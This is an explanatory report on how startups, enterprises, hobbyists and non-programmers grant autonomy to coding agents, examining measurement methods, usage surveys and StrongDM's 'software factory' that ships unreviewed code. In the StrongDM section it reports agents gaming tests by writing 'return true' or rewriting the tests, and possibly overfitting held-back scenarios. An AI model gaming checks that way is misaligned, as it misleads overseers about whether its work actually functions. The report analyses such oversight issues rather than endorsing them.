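# How startups, enterprises, hobbyists and non-programmers differ in the autonomy they give coding agents

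## How autonomy is granted to coding agents, and how it is measured

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software from instructions in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Conventional software lets the model read and edit files and run commands on a computer, so the agent can try something, get an error message and try again. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor and the agent version of GitHub Copilot all work this way. Programmers began using them in large numbers in 2025.

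A user can approve every command a coding agent runs, or give it a single instruction and come back later to a finished feature. A common view is that startups and hobbyists give agents a lot of autonomy, large companies restrict them, and people who cannot code accept whatever the agent produces. People who hold this view attribute the differences to how much risk an organization will accept, how old and entangled its code is, and how skilled the user is. Testing it requires a measure of autonomy, and the measures in use can rank the same two users in opposite orders.

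### The agent loop

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, define a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, in order to complete a given goal. A tool is any operation that the surrounding software can carry out for the model, such as opening a file or running a command. The loop has four steps:

1. The software sends the model everything that has happened so far. At the start that is only the task.
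2. It searches the model's reply for tool calls and for a sign that the task is complete.
3. If the reply contains tool calls, the software runs them. For sensitive ones it may first show the user a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse the action.
4. If the task is unfinished, the software adds the reply and the tools' results to the record and returns to step 1.

Anthropic's Claude Code documentation gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. This whole sequence is one turn, which consists of one instruction and all the work the agent does before it stops.

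How often step 3 involves a person depends on the permission mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists several. In Manual mode the agent needs approval for everything except reading, so the four-word instruction above could require three clicks (two test runs and an edit). Another mode lets the agent edit project files without asking, for users who prefer to review the changes afterwards. In auto mode a second model reviews the riskier actions in the user's place and blocks those it classes as dangerous. In bypass mode nearly everything runs unchecked, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.

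### Where a person can step in

The permission prompt is the most visible point of control, but users can also control an agent before, during and after its work. Before the work starts, they can write standing instructions, forbid certain commands, or ask for a plan. Anthropic describes a plan mode in which the agent explores the code, normally without editing it, and then proposes a plan. The user can approve it and let the agent run, approve it but check each edit, or send it back. During the work, pressing Escape stops the agent at once, and a typed correction reaches it as soon as the current tool calls finish. Afterwards, the user can read the changed lines and undo them. Teams usually also use pull requests, which let a colleague review the changes before anyone merges them into the project.

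These controls guard against different problems. An approval prompt can stop a harmful command before it runs. Reviewing the changes afterwards is too late for some commands, because Claude Code's undo function covers file edits but not actions on remote systems, such as deleting a customer database. But a user can approve fifty edits one by one, each seemingly harmless, and end up with a program whose parts do not work together.

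Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about the controls they use. They found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it live, and reviewing its work afterwards. This sequence partly reflects the interview questions, which covered the time before, during and after the agent's work. The developers rarely watched live and talked most about reviewing afterwards. The researchers suspect this is because the developers had already divided the work into small pieces. One developer read and approved every line in software that other people's systems relied on. Another, building throwaway prototypes, was happy to let the agent "just run wild". These two accounts suggest that an agent's freedom may depend at least as much on the task as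 on the developer.

### Adoption, autonomy and scrutiny

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. This is a reasonable everyday definition, but it combines two things that can vary independently. Autonomy in a narrower sense is how much the agent does and decides before a person steps in. Scrutiny is how closely a person examines the actions or the code, whenever that happens. Adoption is whether somebody uses an agent at all.

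Adoption is the easiest to observe from outside. Agents leave configuration files in public code repositories and often sign their changes as co-author. Robbes and colleagues use these traces to estimate that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted a coding agent by February 2026. The co-author line is the same whether the developer approved every action or left the agent unsupervised, and users can switch it off.

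For autonomy proper, studies use at least six measures.

**Permission mode** is the most direct measure because it records what the user allowed, though the setting may simply be the vendor's default. It can also mislead about oversight. In Anthropic's data, experienced users approve everything automatically in more of their sessions than newcomers do, but they also interrupt the agent in more of their turns (about 9%, against 5%). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, but acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks.

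**Length of a turn** is the time between when the agent starts work and when it stops. The median in Claude Code was about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A faster model shortens a turn even if it has just as much freedom, and a more ambitious task lengthens it. When the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, Anthropic guessed that the user base had doubled, or that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. A doubled user base could change the figures without anyone behaving differently, because the sample would include different people (a composition effect).

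**Actions per instruction** counts tool calls instead of minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) puts the average at around ten, and higher for users who know more about the task. Speed does not distort this count, though the way a model divides up its work presumably does.

**Share of decisions** is probably the measure closest to what people usually mean by autonomy. In the same study, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session, classify each as planning (what to do, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, which commands to run), and attribute it to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The measure tracks the number of actions, since the agent took about 16 actions per turn where it controlled the planning and about eight where the user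 kept control of execution. These results all depend on the model's interpretation of the transcripts.

**The automation label** comes from the Economic Index reports, in which Anthropic (2025) sorts conversations into automation, where the AI performs the task, and augmentation, where it works on the task with the user. In April 2025, 79% of Claude Code conversations counted as automation. Nearly half of those were "feedback loops", in which the agent does the work but the user keeps returning with error messages or other results. So a high automation figure can include a lot of human involvement, some of it just copying and pasting.

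**Share of code written by the agent** can be measured only with a line-by-line record of who wrote what. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has such a record for developers who chose to log their sessions in public repositories. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the user finally saved to the project. The researchers call this "vibe coding", an unfortunate choice because the term usually refers to whether the user reads the code. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected early on to using the term for all programming with AI. He defends a narrower meaning, which is having an agent write code and accepting it without reading it. Many users in SWE-chat's agent-written sessions were not doing that. The most common type of user in those sessions, at 37%, was the "expert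 nitpicker", the researchers' term for someone who corrects the agent's output meticulously while keeping a stable goal.

Evidence on scrutiny, meaning whether anyone read the code, is thinner. Logs capture interruptions and complaints, but a user can notice that a button doesn't work without reading the code. Otherwise, researchers mostly have to ask users, who tend to overstate how careful they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 74% said they review an agent's changes by hand. Of the 107 who went on to questions about permissions, 48% said they read the requests carefully and 21% said they approve by default.

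An approved permission prompt is also poor evidence that the user reviewed the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The 93% alone does not prove inattention, since most requests may well deserve approval.

### Two invented users

Suppose an engineer at a software company wants to replace an outdated payment library. She specifies the new library, the parts of the program to leave alone and the tests that must pass. Then she turns on auto mode and gives one instruction. The agent works for 40 minutes and takes 120 actions. She reads all 600 changed lines, rewrites 30 of them herself and saves the result.

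A pottery studio owner who cannot read code wants a web page for booking classes. He keeps Claude Code in Manual mode because the approval prompts feel safer. Over half an hour he gives eight instructions, several of them pasted error messages, and the agent takes about five actions after each. He clicks "yes" 25 times and never opens a file. The agent decides where to store customers' details, whether customers need a password and what happens when a class is full.

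| Measure | Engineer | Studio owner | Who gives the agent more autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | Auto | Manual | Engineer |
| Length of a turn | 40 minutes | About 4 minutes | Engineer |
| Actions per instruction | 120 | 5 | Engineer |
| Planning decisions made by the user | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Studio owner |
| Automation label | Automation | Automation (feedback loop) | Neither |
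| Code written by the agent | 95% | 100% | Studio owner |
| Changed lines read before acceptance | All | None | Measures scrutiny, not autonomy |

A study of permission modes would classify the studio owner as the more cautious of the two. A study of authorship would classify his session as vibe coding and the engineer's as collaborative, because her 30 lines bring the agent's share of the code below 99%. Both would be right about what they measured. The engineer's reading of the code, which matters most for whether bad code gets through, might not appear in a vendor's data, since she could do it in her own editor or on the pull request page after the session ended.

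People who can read code do not always read it. Willison (2026), an experienced programmer who had insisted that vibe coding differs from professional work with agents, found that the two had started to converge in his own practice.

### Who belongs to which group

The four groups are defined by different criteria. "Startup" and "enterprise" describe types of organization. A startup is a young, small company, and an enterprise is a large, established one. "Hobbyist" describes a purpose, which is to build software for oneself rather than for an employer or customers. "Non-programmer" describes a level of skill, and means someone who cannot read or write code well enough to judge it, whatever their job. Researchers separated purpose from skill before coding agents existed. *End User Software Engineering* covers people who program to support their own work or hobbies, and treats programming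 experience as "an independent concern", giving the example of system administrators and scientists who program very well but only as a means to something else.

A founder who cannot code is both a startup user and a non-programmer. An enterprise engineer becomes a hobbyist when working on a weekend project, and may well behave differently there. Of the respondents Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 31% said they are more careful with requests at work than on personal projects. Data that assign each person permanently to one group will obscure this difference, but classifying each session separately can preserve it if the classification is correct.

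Vendors with millions of transcripts usually have a model classify them. For its 2025 study, Anthropic had a model infer from each conversation whether the project belonged to a startup, an enterprise or an individual, and warned that these were guesses from incomplete information. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic classified use as personal, educational or work. In the study of expertise, Anthropic could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions, and rated expertise by the task at hand, not by job title. An accountant who has never used Python but specifies exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce counts as an expert in that study, but as a non-programmer by the definition above.

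Researchers can ask survey respondents directly about the organization they work for, but they don't always do so. Salerno and colleagues recorded company size for their 18 interviewees, with cutoffs at 50 and 500 employees. One interviewee was from a startup and 13 were from large enterprises. They did not ask about company size in their larger survey, so its answers cannot be split that way. Researchers who study public code cannot ask, so they rely on the project's age, size or number of contributors. But a repository with a single contributor could be a hobby, a startup's first product or an enterprise engineer's experiment.

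Subscription plans are an imperfect guide to user type, even though they come from billing records rather than guesswork. A freelancer with paying clients and a hobbyist may hold the same individual plan, and the plan itself can affect the autonomy being studied. In September 2026, new Claude Code sessions in the terminal generally started in auto mode on the individual and small-team plans and in Manual mode on Enterprise plans. Anthropic has since removed this difference in newer versions. Anyone comparing permission modes across plans that month would have found enterprises more cautious even if no user had changed the setting.

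## The 2025 estimate that startups lead enterprises in using Claude Code

In a study published on 28 April 2025, Anthropic concluded that startups were the main early adopters of Claude Code and that enterprises lagged behind. It classed 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation but did not report a rate for each kind of organization, so the study cannot show whether startups gave the agent more autonomy than enterprises did.

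### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic analyzed 500,000 coding interactions from 6 to 13 April 2025. They came from Claude Code and from the chat website Claude.ai, and Anthropic gave the two products equal weight. Claude Code was still a niche product. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) puts its use at work that spring at roughly 3% of professional developers. (JetBrains makes programming tools, including AI ones, and surveys developers regularly.)

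A model sorted the conversations into five patterns, two of which count as automation. In the first, "directive" conversations, the user hands over the whole task and does little else. These made up 43.8% of conversations on Claude Code and 27.5% on Claude.ai. The second, feedback loops, made up 35.8% and 21.3%. Allowing for rounding, the two patterns add up to automation rates of 79% on Claude Code and 49% on Claude.ai. The other three patterns (refining something together, learning from the AI, and asking it to check work) count as augmentation.

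Much of that 30-point gap probably comes from the products, since someone using a chat website usually has to copy code back and forth. The same developer could have a directive conversation in Claude Code and a collaborative one on Claude.ai without being any more cautious in the second.

Anthropic treated its results on types of project as more preliminary than the rest, because its analysis tool had to guess the type. The model could label a conversation unclassifiable, but it did so for only 2% of those on Claude Code and 5% on Claude.ai. These rates are surprisingly low, because a request to fix a login form rarely reveals who employs the person asking, and a hobbyist planning a subscription app may talk about pricing and early users just as a startup founder would.

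Anthropic has since described a weakness of the tool in an account of lending it to outside researchers. A researcher writes a question, and the model answers it for every conversation. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because the researchers see only the totals, not the conversations.

### 13% or 23.8%

Anthropic's study gives two different figures for enterprise work's share of Claude Code conversations. The opening summary attributes 33% of conversations to startup work and 13% to enterprise work, while the body gives 32.9% and 23.8%.

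The 13% may actually be startups' share of Claude.ai usage. In the body of the report, Anthropic describes startups' 32.9% share of Claude Code as "nearly 20% higher" than their Claude.ai usage. If that means 20 percentage points, startups accounted for about 13% of Claude.ai usage. The chart of project types shows each product as a dot, so the startup row would have dots at about 13% and 33%. Whoever wrote the summary could have taken both numbers from that row and mistaken the lower one for the enterprise figure. This is an inference, since Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy.

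"Nearly 20% higher" is better read as 20 percentage points, which would put startups at 13% of Claude.ai, than as a fifth, which would put them at around 27% or 28%. Anthropic reports that students, academics, people building personal projects and people following tutorials together made up half of all interactions across the two products. If startups had 13% of Claude.ai, everything other than startup and enterprise work comes to 61% there and 43% on Claude Code, an average of 52%, which is enough to include that half. If startups had 27.5%, the average is only 45%, which is too little. The percentage-point reading also makes the mislabelling more plausible.

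The correction changes the size of the startups' lead. They had about two and a half times as many conversations as enterprises if the enterprise figure is 13%, but about 1.4 times as many if it is 23.8%. The press overlooked this. MediaPost's *Anthropic*, a commentary for the advertising trade, gives both enterprise figures within two paragraphs, without comment. RTInsights' *Report Shows AI Driving Automation in Software Development* (2025) repeated in July that startups were "leading adoption".

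### Shares of use, adoption rates and automation rates

Even the corrected figures are shares of conversations, so they don't show which group has the higher adoption rate. An adoption rate needs a count of all the developers in each group, including those who don't use the tool. Suppose startups employ 1,000 developers and produce 330 conversations, while enterprises employ 4,000 and produce 240. Then startups have 0.33 conversations per developer and enterprises 0.06, a gap of more than five to one. If startups employed more of the developers, the gap would shrink or reverse. Conversation counts also differ from user counts, because one enthusiast who starts 50 sessions in a week counts 50 times.

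The sample also left out many of the people who matter most in a comparison with enterprises. Anthropic excluded its Team and Enterprise plans, and acknowledged that it had therefore probably undercounted enterprise work on Claude.ai. It also lists API usage, in which a customer's software sends requests to the model, among the exclusions. Claude Code sessions that ran through Anthropic's own API did count, but those that a company ran through an outside cloud provider did not. All this makes the size of the startups' lead very uncertain, though the lead itself is plausible.

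On whether startups automate more, the study is no help at all. Take startups at 33% of Claude Code conversations, enterprises at 24% and everyone else at 43%. Many combinations of automation rates produce the same overall 79%, including these two:

| Group | Share of conversations | Automation rate if startups automate more | Automation rate if enterprises automate more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | 33% | 90% | 60% |
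| Enterprises | 24% | 60% | 90% |
| Everyone else | 43% | about 81% | about 87% |
| All conversations | 100% | 79% | 79% |

In the first case, 29.7 of every 100 conversations are automated ones from startups (33 × 0.9) and 14.4 are automated ones from enterprises (24 × 0.6). The remaining 34.9 automated conversations come from everyone else, whose rate is therefore 34.9 ÷ 43, or about 81%. The second case uses the same calculation with the startup and enterprise rates swapped.

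The published totals are consistent with an automation rate anywhere from 12.5% to 100% for enterprises and from 36% to 100% for startups. Out of 100 conversations, 21 were not automation. The lower limit for enterprises assumes that all 21 were enterprise conversations, which leaves only three of the enterprises' 24 automated. The upper limit assumes that none were. The startup range comes from the same calculation. The real rates are surely less extreme than these limits, but the totals don't narrow the ranges any further.

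A gap between startups and enterprises can also appear when both automate at the same rate within each product. Suppose that both automate 79% of their conversations on Claude Code and 49% on Claude.ai, and that startups' share of Claude.ai was indeed 13%. Across both products, startups would then automate about 70% of their conversations and enterprises about 63%. The seven-point gap arises because startups did a larger share of their coding in Claude Code, where both groups automate more. So if small companies choose agents and large ones choose other tools, small companies will look more willing to delegate even if their developers are no more willing than those at large companies.

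### Which tools small and large companies use

By early 2026, Gergely Orosz had surveyed readers of The Pragmatic Engineer, his newsletter for software engineers, about the AI tools they use at work. *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Orosz, 2026) reports that 906 people responded. At the smallest companies, 75% used Claude Code, far more than used any other tool. At large companies, GitHub Copilot was ahead. The website COR Summit, summarizing the survey, puts Copilot at 56% in companies with more than 10,000 employees.

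The 75% and the 56% are shares of different groups using different tools. Most respondents used two to four AI tools, so an engineer at a bank could count as a user of both Copilot and Claude Code. Sawers (2026), in *Developers love Claude Code, but Microsoft’s reach gives Copilot the enterprise edge*, points out that only about 140 respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points on either side of the 56%, and this sample was self-selected from a newsletter's readers. Respondents had a median of 11 to 15 years of experience, and a third were engineering leaders.

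Still, JetBrains also found that Copilot was more popular in large companies. In January 2026 it surveyed over 10,000 professional developers, mostly recruited through social media advertisements that did not mention AI. Copilot's share was 29% overall and 40% in companies with more than 5,000 employees. Two surveys with such different recruitment are unlikely to share the same bias, so large companies probably do prefer Copilot.

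Orosz suspects that part of the reason is that Claude Code was only about nine months old at the time, and companies with slow approval procedures had not yet approved it. In his survey, the share of people who said they often experiment with tools varied with company size in much the same way as the share using Claude Code. That fits his theory, but the same pattern could appear if people who like to experiment prefer to work at small companies.

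For *Deepdive* (2026), Orosz asked ten technology companies, ranging from five employees to 1,500 or more, how they choose their tools. Companies with fewer than about 60 engineers decided quickly and informally. At a logistics startup with five engineers, the developers suggest new tools and try them for two weeks. The head of engineering then decides largely on how everyone felt about them, and told Orosz that he uses no hard measurements.

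At companies with 150 engineers or more, other considerations came in:

- A European software company with 500 employees already had a contract with Microsoft, so it gave Copilot to its developers at $19 a month each. When they asked for Claude Code or Cursor, the company had no budget for them. Legal and IT could not agree on an approval process, partly because of concerns about the EU's AI Act, and for six months the company approved nothing new. A senior engineer there was sure that colleagues were paying for unapproved tools themselves.
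- A cloud infrastructure company with 900 employees also started with Copilot because it was already a Microsoft customer. Its executives balked at going from $40 a month per developer to $65 for Cursor, let alone about $150 for Claude Code.
- At a public company with 2,000 employees, the engineering leader in charge of productivity named security as the biggest hurdle. Young toolmakers often lacked the compliance work that the company required.

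Risk tolerance explains only some of this. The security review at the last company clearly reflects it, as do worries about regulation. But an existing Microsoft contract and a $19 budget would have led managers to Copilot even if they weren't at all worried about what an agent might do to their code. Company size wasn't decisive either. Wealthsimple, a Canadian financial company with about 1,500 employees, gave Claude Code to all its engineers because its chief technology officer was convinced of its value.

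Tool shares also change too fast for any of these figures to describe a lasting difference. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, only a few months after the January survey:

| Tool used at work | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

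The two columns come from different surveys, which may explain a difference of a few points but is unlikely to explain a doubling. Orosz theorized that large companies would adopt Claude Code once their approvals came through, and a rise this steep suggests that many did. JetBrains' summer figures can't confirm this, though, because they aren't split by company size. The 2025 study's data is from before most Claude Code users had tried the tool, so it is a poor basis for concluding that enterprises avoid it.

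### What tool choice reveals about autonomy

Both surveys mainly measure adoption, and a tool's name doesn't always show even whether someone uses an agent. Copilot began as an assistant that suggests code while the engineer types, and later gained agent features. Someone who ticks "Copilot" may be accepting suggested lines or having it prepare a whole pull request. At the European company with 500 employees, many developers did not know whether they could use its agents. Some of the very largest companies also build their own agents. Orosz mentions Goose at the payments company Block and Jetski at Google. A survey that lists only commercial products may count an engineer who uses one of these all day as having no agent.

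Orosz asked about agents directly, and 55% of respondents said they use them regularly. He splits this figure by seniority (63% of the most senior engineers, 46% of team leads and engineering managers) but not by company size. A split of agent use by company size would have been more useful here than the split by tool.

Claude Code users vary widely in how much of their code agents write. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which uses the same summer survey, reports developers' estimates of how much of their code from the previous month agents had written entirely. Of those who mainly used Claude Code, 32% put it above 80%, compared with 42% for Codex, 28% for Cursor and 22% for all developers. The share varied at least as much by region. It was between 32% and 35% in China, Japan and South Korea, and about 16% in Europe and the UK.

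JetBrains suggests that as Claude Code became mainstream, its users were no longer mostly advanced users of agents. If that is right, tool choice was a better clue to autonomy in April 2025, when only enthusiasts had Claude Code, than it is now. But this explanation is a guess about why Codex users score higher, and the survey did not follow the same people over time. The figures are self-reported, and they measure how much of the code agents write, which can be high even when an engineer approves every edit.

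There is some evidence that the amount of human review also differs by tool. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 pull requests by agents that developers merged into public repositories in May and early June 2026, all in projects that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). A human reviewer appeared on GitHub for 78.3% of Copilot's pull requests and 33.3% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's users may review more code than these figures suggest, because many of the engineers in Orosz's survey keep a code editor open beside Claude Code and review the changes there as they come in. A developer who does that before opening a pull request leaves no record of the review on GitHub. The sample of 230 pull requests across six tools is also too small to separate the effect of the tool from that of the projects where people use it.

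Adoption reveals little about autonomy, and this is clearest in the overall numbers. By the summer of 2026, JetBrains found that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, while in a Stack Overflow (2026) survey that spring, 63% of technologists rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The samples differ, but most developers could easily belong to both groups.

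### Later data by type of customer

Neither the 2025 study nor any later dataset gives separate automation rates for startups and enterprises, though several later datasets come close in some respects.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found automation in 77% of a million records from August 2025 in which business customers' software called the model through Anthropic's API. On Claude.ai, the split between automation and augmentation was nearly even. If API customers represent enterprises, this suggests that businesses delegate more than individuals, the reverse of the usual view. But when a program sends the model a thousand invoices to sort, there is no person for the model to collaborate with. The records also cover every kind of task, with fewer than half in computing and mathematics, and the customers could be of any size. Each record is a single request and reply, sometimes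 from the middle of a longer session, so the analysis can miss a person who steps in later.

Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed over 1,100 developers. Okuneva reports in *The automation shift* that 67% of those at small and medium-sized businesses rated agents effective for "vibe coding", against 52% at enterprises. Vibe coding here means creating apps through conversational instructions, whether or not anyone reads the code. Sonar asked whether agents work for this, which doesn't show how much developers delegate to them, though people may well delegate more when they think it works. The difference could also come from the kind of code involved. It is easier for an agent to build a small app from scratch than to fit a feature into a system with 15 years of history, and small companies presumably have more of the first kind of work.

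Using OpenAI's data, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of active individual users used Codex over 28 days, compared with 17.3% of organizational users and nearly all OpenAI workers. These figures again measure adoption, and the differences mostly reflect who is in each group. The individual users include everyone who asks ChatGPT for recipes or help with homework, so we can't infer from their low rate of Codex use how hobbyist programmers behave.

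The researchers also compared how much the models wrote, measured in tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens for individuals, 63% for organizations and 99.8% for OpenAI employees. So among individuals, the fewer than 1% who use Codex accounted for about a sixth of the output. But tokens measure how much work an agent does, not how autonomously it works, since it produces just as many when its user checks each step. Some of the tokens also go into work other than software. OpenAI reports that since August 2025 the number of Codex users who are not developers has grown 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organizations.

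Enterprises also differ widely from one another. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the heaviest-using tenth of enterprise customers produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user in June 2026 as firms in the middle of the range. Some gap is inevitable because OpenAI selects the top tenth by that measure, but its growth from 2.6 times in January is more informative. A single average for enterprises hides these differences, so comparing it with a figure for startups could easily mislead.

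The OpenAI researchers report one measure that is closer to autonomy, the number of agents a person runs at once, since someone running five agents cannot watch them all. In a week in June 2026, about 64% of individual Codex users and 67% of organizational users never ran more than one at a time, so the two groups barely differed. Among OpenAI's own staff the figure was 11%, and more than a quarter of them ran five or more. This does not fit a simple rule that big companies hold their agents back, because OpenAI is large and has a great deal to lose from a bad change to its code. But its staff are unusual in that cost, access and training are hardly obstacles for them.

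## A small company team that ships code nobody has read

The belief that startups supervise their coding agents less than enterprises do rests largely on individual cases, because usage totals can't show whether it is true. One of the best documented cases is a three-person team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can log in to servers and databases. The team's rule is that nobody writes or reads code. It checks its software by testing it in large numbers of simulated customer situations. This is close to the most autonomy a team can give its agents. But StrongDM was already an established supplier to large companies when it described the practice in February 2026, and at least one actual startup had tried the same thing and gone back to reading code.

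### The team and its rules

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team on 14 July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. Its two rules, given in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), are that people must not write code and must not review it. McCarthy calls the result a software factory. The idea came from a change he noticed in late 2024. Until then, a model that worked on a program for a long time accumulated errors until the program collapsed. With a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, running in the code editor Cursor's "YOLO mode" (a bypass mode), long runs began to improve the program.

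Willison (2026), who doesn't work for StrongDM, describes a visit to the team in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking*. He went in October 2025 with a small group of invited guests, confirms that the team had three people, and saw working demos of the main parts of the factory. He reports no tests of his own.

By Willison's own narrow definition this is vibe coding, but the team does far more checking by other means than a novice would.

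### What replaces reading the code

The team first relied on ordinary automated tests, small programs that check whether other code gives the right answer, but the agents cheated. An agent that only has to pass a narrow test can write "return true", an instruction that reports success whether or not the code works. If the test is in the same codebase, the agent can also rewrite the test.

StrongDM's answer was to judge the software from outside. Suppose the team wants a program that removes a departing employee's access to the company's accounts. (The example is invented, but the steps are StrongDM's.)

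1. Someone supplies a starting point, which StrongDM's *The Principles* calls a seed. It can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. Here it might be "when someone leaves, remove their access to Slack, Jira and Google Drive within five minutes".
2. The team prepares scenarios, which are stories about what a user does and needs. In one, an employee leaves while her colleagues still depend on a folder she owns. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, so that the agents writing the program can't fit it to them.
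3. Agents write the program and run it against imitations of Slack, Jira and Google Drive.
4. Simulated users go through the scenarios many times, and a language model judges whether each run would probably have satisfied a real user. McCarthy calls the share of satisfactory runs "satisfaction".
5. The results go back to the agents, which revise the program. The loop repeats until the held-back scenarios pass and keep passing.

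The imitations matter because thousands of tests an hour against the real Slack would hit usage limits and could look like abuse. The team had agents build copies of six services: Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive, Google Sheets and Okta, which manages employees' logins. As Willison understood it, they gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that answers requests as the service would. Taylor later said he aimed for full compatibility with the popular code libraries for connecting to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences.

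A satisfaction score counts all failures equally, which is a weakness for security software. A score of 98% over 1,000 runs might be fine if the 20 unsatisfactory runs were slow, but not if they left former employees with access to the company's files. McCarthy doesn't say what score the team requires before a release.

The held-back scenarios also don't stay entirely hidden. Each time a program fails one and the agents revise it, they get some information about that scenario, so over many rounds they could still end up fitting the program to the scenarios.

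The factory gives agents far more control over execution than over planning. StrongDM's *Techniques* separates interactive work from fully specified work, and agents run from start to finish unaided only on the second kind. People still decide what the software should do and what counts as success. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Software factories and the agentic moment* argued that the specifications and scenarios are now the real code, and that humans manage them as they used to manage code. That is a bit strong, because agents fill in many details that aren't in the specifications. But this team would rank as much more hands-on under a measure based on planning decisions than under one based on permission prompts.

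### What it built and what it cost

StrongDM's *Factory* describes the output as production code. The team's products include CXDB, which stores agents' conversation histories and the results of their tool calls, and StrongDM ID, a login system. CXDB is public and has about 32,000 lines of code. The team also published Attractor, the coding agent at the center of the factory, but only as three detailed specification documents, so anyone who wants the program has to get their own agent to write it.

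When Willison visited, the team was building software to manage users' permissions across several connected services. It is unclear whether the factory was used for the main product StrongDM's customers already had. Chauhan recalls that when the team taught its methods to other engineers at work, their first question was always about the company's main code repository, which suggests most of the company still worked in other ways. McCarthy's account includes no defect counts or incident records, so outsiders can't compare the factory's software with code that people have reviewed.

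McCarthy says a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month per engineer, or $60,000 for a team of three. The $1,000 is a target, and McCarthy doesn't say what his team spent. Willison, who gets by on a $200-a-month subscription, finds the approach much less interesting at $20,000 a month per engineer, because a company would need very profitable products to pay for it.

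### Whether StrongDM counts as a startup

StrongDM isn't a startup in the usual sense. On its blog, it advertises customers in the Fortune 100 and a place in the research firm Gartner's ranking of its market. TechIntelPro's *Delinea Acquires StrongDM to Redefine Identity Security* (2026) reported on 16 January, three weeks before McCarthy's account appeared, that Delinea, another security company, had agreed to buy it. The sale closed on 5 March, according to Ordman's announcement for Delinea (2026). The team was more like a small laboratory inside an established company, though it had several advantages that people associate with startups.

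One was that the team had few people to consult. McCarthy was on the team and was also the company's chief technology officer, so he could adopt a rule against code review on the first day. At the 500-person European software company in Orosz's interviews, legal and IT couldn't agree on how to approve a new tool.

Expertise was less evenly spread. Zero Shot Press' *The Software Factory* (2026) credits McCarthy with two decades of experience, including building an engineering group of more than 70 people at an earlier company. Chauhan says he joined straight from college. So such a team doesn't have to be all veterans, but it probably helps to have one who knows how software tends to fail.

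The team also started with new code, and practitioners disagree about how much that matters. In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), on his site web.navan.dev, Chauhan argues that old codebases are good candidates because they have years of bug reports, tests and incident records from which to build checks, though he says a badly neglected codebase needs stabilizing first. *Designing Software for Software Factories* goes further and advises against starting a product as a factory at all, because agents in a brand-new project have no existing patterns to follow and the code becomes bloated and hard to understand.

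A high tolerance for risk may not explain why the StrongDM team shipped code nobody had read. Willison remarks that security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code, and StrongDM would be among the most cautious companies if the sensitivity of a company's business determined how much freedom it gave agents. But a new program with few users can do less damage than a change to a product that large customers already rely on, so the team may have been taking a smaller risk than the company's business suggests.

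Large companies have tried parts of this too. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a memo by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, discusses a team at OpenAI that worked with "no manually typed code at all". This follows StrongDM's first rule but not necessarily the second, since people can read code they didn't type.

### Shared blind spots and security flaws

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), an essay published two days after McCarthy's account, objects that the same kind of model both writes and judges the software. Testing works partly because a tester makes different assumptions from the programmer. If neither model considers that a former employee's phone may stay logged in after her account closes, every scenario can pass while she can still read the company's messages.

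The more scenarios people think up themselves, the less serious this objection is. According to the essay, no human wrote the tests. According to StrongDM's blog, humans define the scenarios that the software must handle, but McCarthy shows a screen for curating "synthetic" scenarios. Models probably draft many of the scenarios, and people choose among them and adjust them.

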